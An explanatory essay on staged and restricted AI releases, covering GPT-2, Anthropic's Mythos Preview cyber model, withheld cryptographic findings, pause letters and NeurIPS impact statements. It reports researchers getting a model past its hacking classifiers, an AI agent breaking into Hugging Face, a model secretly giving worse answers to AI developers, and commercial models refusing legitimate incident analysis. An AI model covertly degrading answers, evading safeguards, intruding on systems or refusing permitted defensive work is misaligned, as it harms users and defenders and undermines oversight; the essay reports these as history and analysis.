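Developers withheld what people needed to use their models, but they published much of the information rivals needed to build similar ones. EleutherAI copied its hyperparameters from GPT-3 because it lacked the resources to search for good ones. Cottier guessed that copying them saved two weeks, with a range of zero to six weeks. The eventual release of code and weights probably did little for the leading laboratories, which had their own. Cottier was 90% confident that code published after such a delay would speed up their next large models by no more than a month.

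This pattern does not show whether safety or money was the main reason. A company might keep the weights on its own servers so that it can refuse harmful requests, or so that it can charge for each request. The published hyperparameters are better evidence, because a company concerned only with staying ahead would have kept them secret. Cottier thinks developers published them to make their results credible and to attract good researchers, who like recognition for their work.

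Ethical and commercial motives are easier to tell apart in some cases. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights within nine months and had no product to protect, so concern about misuse and future norms is the most plausible explanation for the delay. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were Google's most important reason for not releasing its language models. Google was also reluctant to use them in its own products, which is hard to explain as protection of a business, though it may have been protecting its reputation. Commercial motives took over at AI21, which withheld a model in 2019 out of respect for OpenAI but by 2021 was selling access to a much larger one. Publishing that model's weights would have undercut the service.

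Safety concerns probably helped make withholding respectable, and commercial interests then sustained the practice. In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more closed on average, mainly because of the value of staying ahead. In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 without disclosing even its size, citing both competition and safety. It also withheld the methods that developers had still shared in the GPT-3 period.

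In late 2026 the largest American developers still keep the weights of their best models private, although open-weight models of similar quality follow within months. After GPT-2, OpenAI released no major open-weight language models until gpt-oss in August 2025. The technology OpenAI withheld in 2019 is now trivial to reproduce. In May 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reported that a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20. Releasing one model in several sizes over many months never became common, but developers now often give a few chosen users access first, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

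## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their code before other AI developers had similar models. Sixty-three days after the announcement, Anthropic released a version of comparable or slightly greater ability to everyone, with safeguards that block most hacking requests.

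Anthropic wanted its partners to use the restricted release to fix software flaws, whereas OpenAI had spent the months between its GPT-2 releases mostly watching for misuse. The result of Anthropic's approach is easier to check. By November, maintainers of open-source software had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### Why Anthropic limited access

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things its developers never intended, such as crash the machine or take control of it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Attackers and defenders both start by finding the mistake, so a model that is good at this helps both. The defender then has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. The attacker needs a working exploit and a machine without the fix.

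Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, and it did nearly all of this work without human guidance.

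Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the skill came from the same general improvements that every other lab was pursuing, so rivals were likely to catch up whatever Anthropic did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that the skill was real and found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured.

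Anthropic called its response Project Glasswing. It gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, to search their own software and widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists power, water, healthcare and communications as the main sectors.

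Some fixes came before the announcement. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced what appears to be the OpenBSD fix to 25 March, almost two weeks earlier.

### What the public got on 9 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the vetted organisations. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. If they detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities by training on its answers, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too. It said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

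The classifiers seem fairly strong. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's hacking tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a general way around the safeguards, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

The public therefore waited 63 days for the model's other abilities, such as writing ordinary software, as a side effect of the restriction, since nobody had objected to those abilities. The restriction on hacking continued after June. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals who apply, but ordinary users still get a version with hacking blocked.

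Anthropic did not stop developing such models. Its staff had been using Mythos since February, and by October the company was offering vetted users Mythos 5.1. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company's safety policy probably required it to publish its risk assessment of the model before 7 April, because people were already using the model by then. The restriction did take staff away from other work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on these safeguards.

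The same post describes a second delay, which the US government imposed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

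Anthropic said that much weaker models, including one with open weights, could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interferes with more routine programming. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. If Anthropic's account is right, the order kept many people from using the model because of an ability they could easily get elsewhere.

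### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found about 400 of them in its own systems. Most partners have not published how many they repaired, so outsiders cannot judge the extent of the repairs, which were probably the project's largest benefit. Mozilla, an exception, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

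The record is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic's current page (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November counts. The November counts include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
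|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled. Some of these aren't real flaws, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. Patches also protect only people who install them, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

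A shortage of people limits how quickly the flaws get fixed. Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws and write reports, and then maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to design the fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers. So for much of this software, having someone available to make the repair was more useful than exclusive access to a better model.

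The counts may also overstate how much danger the project removed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Other people had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed list when the total in its summary was 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison from public records.

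### How long attackers had to wait

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, which was based on testing, is close to his.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks, including one where a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

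If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how quickly open models will match the jump in April. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, was still significantly worse than the latest closed models.

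AISI's estimate and the Kimi test measure the gap between models. As with GPT-3, that gap does not show how long Anthropic delayed any attacker. Some attackers might have got around the safeguards on GPT-5.5 without waiting for an open-weight model. Others would have needed longer than the gap, because they lacked the skill to use such a model against a real network. Defenders of a real network may notice an intruder and respond, but AISI's simulated networks have no such defenders.

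The comparison with open-weight models also doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private anyway, so open-weight models would have lagged behind Mythos Preview even if it had gone on sale in April. The restriction withheld hosted access under the safeguards of the time, which Anthropic considered too weak. Nobody has measured how long this delayed any attacker.

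Even a known delay would be useful only if defenders finished their repairs in time. Commey's model of withholding includes a formula for the chance that a selected defender succeeds. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which capable attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance of finishing before both the attackers' success and the end of the head start is

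μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey uses illustrative values of 2.5 for μ, or about five months on average to deploy protection, and 0.95 for λ. With these values, a head start of four months gives a 50% chance, and seven months gives 63%. If protection took two years on average, seven months would give only 20%, and an unlimited head start 34%. Speeding up the repairs would then help much more than withholding the model for longer.

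### The argument over the restriction

Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. He cited maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who had recently seen AI-generated bug reports improve from obvious nonsense to real findings. These reports came from models already in use, so a sudden public release of a stronger one could have overwhelmed maintainers. Anthropic could also lift the restriction later, but it could not undo a wave of attacks.

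Stamos described two possibilities for defenders. If models are only one step beyond human experts, the number of flaws is huge but finite, and defenders can eventually fix them all. If each new model finds types of flaw that nobody had imagined, defenders will have to start again after every release. The head start from a few months' delay would do lasting good in the first case and much less in the second.

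Critics also suspected a publicity stunt. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost nothing had been patched and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for the details. He was right about the patches, at least in open-source software. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, although GPT-5.5 was soon comparable.

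Anthropic did have something to gain from the attention. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before releasing Fable 5, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). The company told Nolan that it chose the date because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic could have had both motives, but a company that only wanted publicity would hardly have kept blocking its paying customers' harmless requests after June.

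The journalist Kelsey Piper raised a different concern, that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Anthropic decided who could defend themselves first, and large American companies dominated its list of launch partners. After the June suspension, the US government at first approved Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for such projects.

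Defenders outside these programmes had to use whatever models were available to them. In July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own internal research models. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, so the incident isn't evidence against Anthropic in particular, but Fable 5's classifiers are designed to catch the same kind of material.

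The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports two conclusions from such cases. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, considers this overstated because a hospital can't adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is a technology company with the staff and hardware to run a large model, so its experience is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with one.

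### Did individual researchers matter?

Anthropic made these decisions as a company, and there was no public appeal from researchers asking it to withhold Mythos Preview. The best evidence of one person's influence concerns Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to study how hackers could misuse its models. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* says he was staggered by what the model could do when he tried it in February, just after it became available for internal review. He later said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. His findings probably influenced the decision, but testing the model was his job, and it is not clear what he recommended or whether the company would have decided differently without him.

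Researchers outside Anthropic had a clearer effect on Fable 5, and they were asking for less restriction. At launch the model was also designed to give worse answers to people building advanced AI, without telling them. Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile", and many developers were furious. As The Batch recounts in *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic quickly changed the system to refuse such requests or openly pass them to a weaker model. The critics got the secrecy removed, but the restriction stayed. Many of them were also customers, which gave them more power over the company than people who sign an appeal usually have.

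The Amazon researchers' finding also led to a change in the safeguards, but through the government's order. Anthropic considered the finding minor and might not have retrained a classifier so quickly without the order.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Other developers restrict access similarly. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In December, OpenAI and Anthropic also withheld research results.

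On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets.

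Anthropic had treated an earlier discovery differently. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings do concern cryptography in use, although the companies say the public faces no immediate threat.

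The companies are continuing the research but withholding publication. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy will not stop adversaries indefinitely either, because the weaknesses are mathematical and anyone with a good enough model could find them without stealing anything, as two companies already have. Rivals also know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, though not where to look.

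Secrecy could still be worthwhile because a remedy already exists and people need time to adopt it. Newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Everyone who relies on the older methods has to replace them, which takes much longer than installing a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with their most critical systems.

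## Open letters asking laboratories to pause

OpenAI held back GPT-2 after building it, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview. Since 2023, researchers have also published letters asking laboratories to wait before training more powerful models. There is no record of any laboratory stopping a training run because of the best-known letter, from March 2023. The main appeals of 2026 came from people inside the laboratories, and in November Anthropic announced that it was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks.

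### The March 2023 letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute, a non-profit that works on technologies it considers a threat to humanity, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

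The letter has 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder, early signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stability AI co-founder Emad Mostaque, AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind.

The request was fairly narrow. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not asking anyone to withdraw products or stop AI research in general. But the FAQs refer to models "larger than GPT-4", while the letter refers to models more powerful than GPT-4. Outsiders could not check either criterion, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size and even a developer can only estimate a model's abilities before training it.

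### What laboratories did in the next six months

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) says that Silicon Valley did not heed the letter. That is true, although only one project that developers made public by 22 September 2023 clearly broke the letter's terms.

| 2023 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | OpenAI | Chief executive Sam Altman said it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time |
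| 19 April | Stability AI | Released StableLM, with up to 7 billion parameters |
| 10 May | Google | Announced PaLM 2 and said it was training a successor, Gemini |
| 11 July | Anthropic | Released Claude 2 |
| 12 July | xAI | Musk announced the company |
| 18 July | Meta | Published the weights of Llama 2 |

The releases were compatible with the letter, which concerned only training, and none of these models was generally stronger than GPT-4. Google, however, released Gemini that December and reported that its largest version beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 standard tests. Epoch AI estimates that training it took more than twice as much computation as training GPT-4. Google was therefore training a more powerful system seven weeks after the institute asked laboratories to stop.

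OpenAI appears to have complied, but Altman did not credit the letter. He said an early version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. More than two years had passed between GPT-3's release and the end of GPT-4's training, so six months without a larger run was normal for the company. Laboratories seldom announce when a run begins, so others may have broken the letter's terms, or cancelled a run, without outsiders knowing.

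Two prominent signers went on to build language models. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter's date, and it released its first model, Grok, in November 2023. Mostaque's company released StableLM four weeks after the letter. Both models were weaker than GPT-4, so neither man broke the terms he had signed. But Musk was founding a competitor to the laboratories he had asked to pause, which gave them a reason to doubt his motives.

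### Debate, laws and company policies

The letter had a clearer effect on public debate. Newspapers around the world covered it, and in a YouGov poll that April, 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause. But nobody had asked the question before the letter, so the poll cannot show that the letter changed anyone's mind. ChatGPT was four months old and GPT-4 had just come out, so people might have become worried without the letter.

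There is some direct evidence that the letter influenced lawmakers. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a response to it. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its core message, and asked for an international summit on very powerful AI. The final Act imposes extra duties on developers of the largest models, but no pause. The Parliament was already debating such rules when the letter appeared, so the letter probably added urgency more than content. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs. This resembles the tracking the institute had requested, but it is weaker evidence of the letter's influence because many other people were advising the White House. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

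The case for an effect on company safety policies rests mostly on timing. On 19 September, three days before the six months ended, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. This was a conditional version of the pause the institute wanted. OpenAI adopted a comparable policy in December. The companies could also have been responding to GPT-4's abilities or to the governments that were starting to question them.

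### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, resigned from Google in the spring of 2023. On 1 May, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He had not signed the March letter, and a few days later he told Reuters that pausing research was completely unrealistic.

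Hinton's departure had no visible effect on Google's work. The company announced Gemini nine days after the interview. But he had left so he could speak out, and he got a larger audience than Redmon had. At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. In 2024 Hinton won a Nobel Prize and supported a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models, but the governor vetoed it.

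Hinton helped make it respectable to talk about the danger, though it is hard to separate his influence from that of the letter and the products. By 2025 he was willing to ask for much more than a pause.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the signers included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Prince Harry and the former Trump aide Steve Bannon also signed. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many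 as for the 2023 letter.

Compliance with this statement is harder to test than compliance with the 2023 letter, which had a starting date and a threshold, though a vague one. Nobody had built superintelligence in 2025, so a laboratory could continue its current work and say it was not violating the ban. No government has adopted the ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, but there is no evidence that the statement prompted him.

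Meanwhile, development sped up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

### Appeals from inside the laboratories

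This feedback, in which AI helps build better AI, was the main subject of the 2026 appeals. On 4 June Anthropic published an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro. Quartz (2026) reported that they wanted a way for developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause development together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier.

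A larger group made a similar request on 28 July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) gives the number of signers a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Unlike the institute's 2023 appeal, which came from outside the laboratories, this one came from many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown.

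In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

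On 12 September, a few days after the resignation, Amodei himself called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies agree on limits to the pace of development and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter.

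Amodei attributed this sudden agreement to faster progress since the summer and to July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which made him fear that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had probably begun his essay before Coxon resigned, since it ran to 3,800 words and committed the company to a new policy. The resignation may have mattered more for the essay's timing and reception than for the agreement itself.

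### The answers from governments and companies

President Trump rejected the calls. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China and that some of his allies considered the warnings exaggerated or self-serving. Congress was divided and did not act. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

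But at the end of September the White House agreed on voluntary safety commitments with leading companies. It also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed both and said the commitments recommended measures like his outside evaluators. The government had thus accepted some oversight but refused to slow development.

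Anthropic has gone furthest among the companies. It let in outside evaluators in October, and on 30 November it announced two limits on its own work. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes them:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.
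- It will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The postponed run is the best evidence so far that calls for a slowdown can affect training. However, the delay is less than a quarter as long as the pause requested in 2023, and only one company has announced one. Outsiders also can't tell how much later the finished model will arrive, since researchers can use the extra weeks to prepare a more efficient run. The man who made the appeal also runs the company, so the delay is weak evidence that researchers without such power can get a run postponed.

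The announcement does not seem to have cost Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

### Whether rivals have to agree first

The usual argument against pausing alone is that competitors would move ahead. Anthropic made this argument before Amodei's essay, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that was missing. Downes (2026) quotes this statement at second hand in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An agreement would remove the problem only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it. American competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that jointly agree to hold back a product can violate it. Amodei therefore wants government support for some forms of coordination.

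The same problem exists between countries. Amodei writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. This lead is probably only months, judging by how soon Chinese open-weight models match American ones. Yet he hopes a slowdown could give safety research "even an extra year or two." That would require either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead, which is one reason he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips.

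In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a year or two would be far too little. Lifland wants the United States to pause before negotiating with China, both to gain time and to show that it is serious. If China insisted on racing, development could resume as slowly as the competition allowed. This answers the claim that agreement must come first, but it depends on China responding to the pause by negotiating rather than by trying to get ahead.

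The 2023 letter called for verification and the participation of all key developers, so its signers knew a pause would need both. Signers can argue that a public appeal may create demand for both. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A company that would accept a slowdown may keep racing because it believes its rivals would refuse. If senior people at all the companies sign the same text, each company learns that the others are open to a slowdown and that they know it is open to one too.

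The events of 2026 partly support Schulman. Amodei adopted the July statement's title as the name of his goal, and the heads of three rival companies agreed with him within a day. However, the signers had only asked for the option of slowing down, which is much easier to agree on than a date. Signers of the 2023 letter had made similar demands without any comparable response from the laboratories, so the new abilities and the Hugging Face attack probably influenced the laboratories more than the wording of any appeal.

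Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That may be right about laboratory experiments, but the institute also wanted to use the six months to set up audits and regulators. In July 2026 Amodei and the other signers still complained that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of development. Starting on those tools earlier would have been useful whatever the models could do.

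Critics also doubt that the companies should be in charge. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Anthropic's delay partly answers him. Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning it. A coordinated slowdown could preserve that lead, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

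### Ways to check a slowdown

Amodei regards outside evaluators as the key to verifying whether a laboratory is keeping its promises. They would have offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early trial of such access. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Rivals who want proof that Anthropic has slowed down would have to trust METR. Publishing everything could defeat the purpose by speeding up those rivals.

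In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He finds the measure useful for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a laboratory could keep its loss constant and still make its models much more capable.

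## Impact statements at machine learning conferences

Conferences have some authority over researchers that the signers of open letters lack, because careers in machine learning depend on publishing at a few conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS used this authority to require an impact statement in every paper, a passage on the work's possible good and bad consequences. It dropped the requirement a year later. Several groups have analysed the statements, so there is good evidence of what authors wrote, but hardly any of whether writing the statements changed what they built.

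### The proposal and the rule

In March 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven other computer scientists published *It's Time to Do Something*. They proposed to reduce the harms of computing through peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference accepts it. Authors would have to discuss the negative consequences of their work as well as the positive ones. According to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, the proposal's goals included making such consequences more visible to other researchers and encouraging work on reducing the harm.

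NeurIPS adopted the idea in February 2020, in the announcement that led to Joseph Redmon's tweet about leaving computer vision. Its instructions to authors (NeurIPS (2020)) and NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) set out most of the procedure:

1. Authors added a section on broader impact after the main text, where it did not count towards the limit of eight pages. If their work was very theoretical, they could write that the discussion was not applicable.
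2. Reviewers said whether the section was adequate. In a separate question, they said whether the paper itself raised ethical concerns, for example because it reinforced unfair bias or had injury as a primary purpose. A "yes" here was an ethics flag, and it was not supposed to affect the paper's score.
3. If the senior reviewer in charge of the paper shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning examined it.

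NeurIPS could reject a paper because its research was unethical, but would not reject one only because its impact statement was poor. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis by the conference's programme chairs, who sent the specialists only 13 papers, each with both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections.

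NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so about one in 700 got this far. Rejection did not keep a paper private either, because NeurIPS let authors post their submissions online. A rejected author lost the prestige of the conference but could still publish the method.

### What authors thought of the rule

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers anonymously through mailing lists, chat groups and social media. About three quarters had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Of those, 84% wrote their impact statement with their co-authors and no outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters believed that the conference had not taken the statements into account at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

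Some respondents were dismissive. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Another expected the statements to become a formality, because authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". Others were glad that the rule forced researchers to think about the effects of their work. Many felt unqualified to do so, and 92% said examples would have helped.

The respondents were few and all volunteers, so the percentages may be well off for the field as a whole. The finding about time is more believable because it fits the length of the statements, most of which were a short paragraph. The questions covered how people wrote the statement, whether it affected acceptance and what they thought of the rule, but not whether anyone had changed a project.

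### What authors wrote

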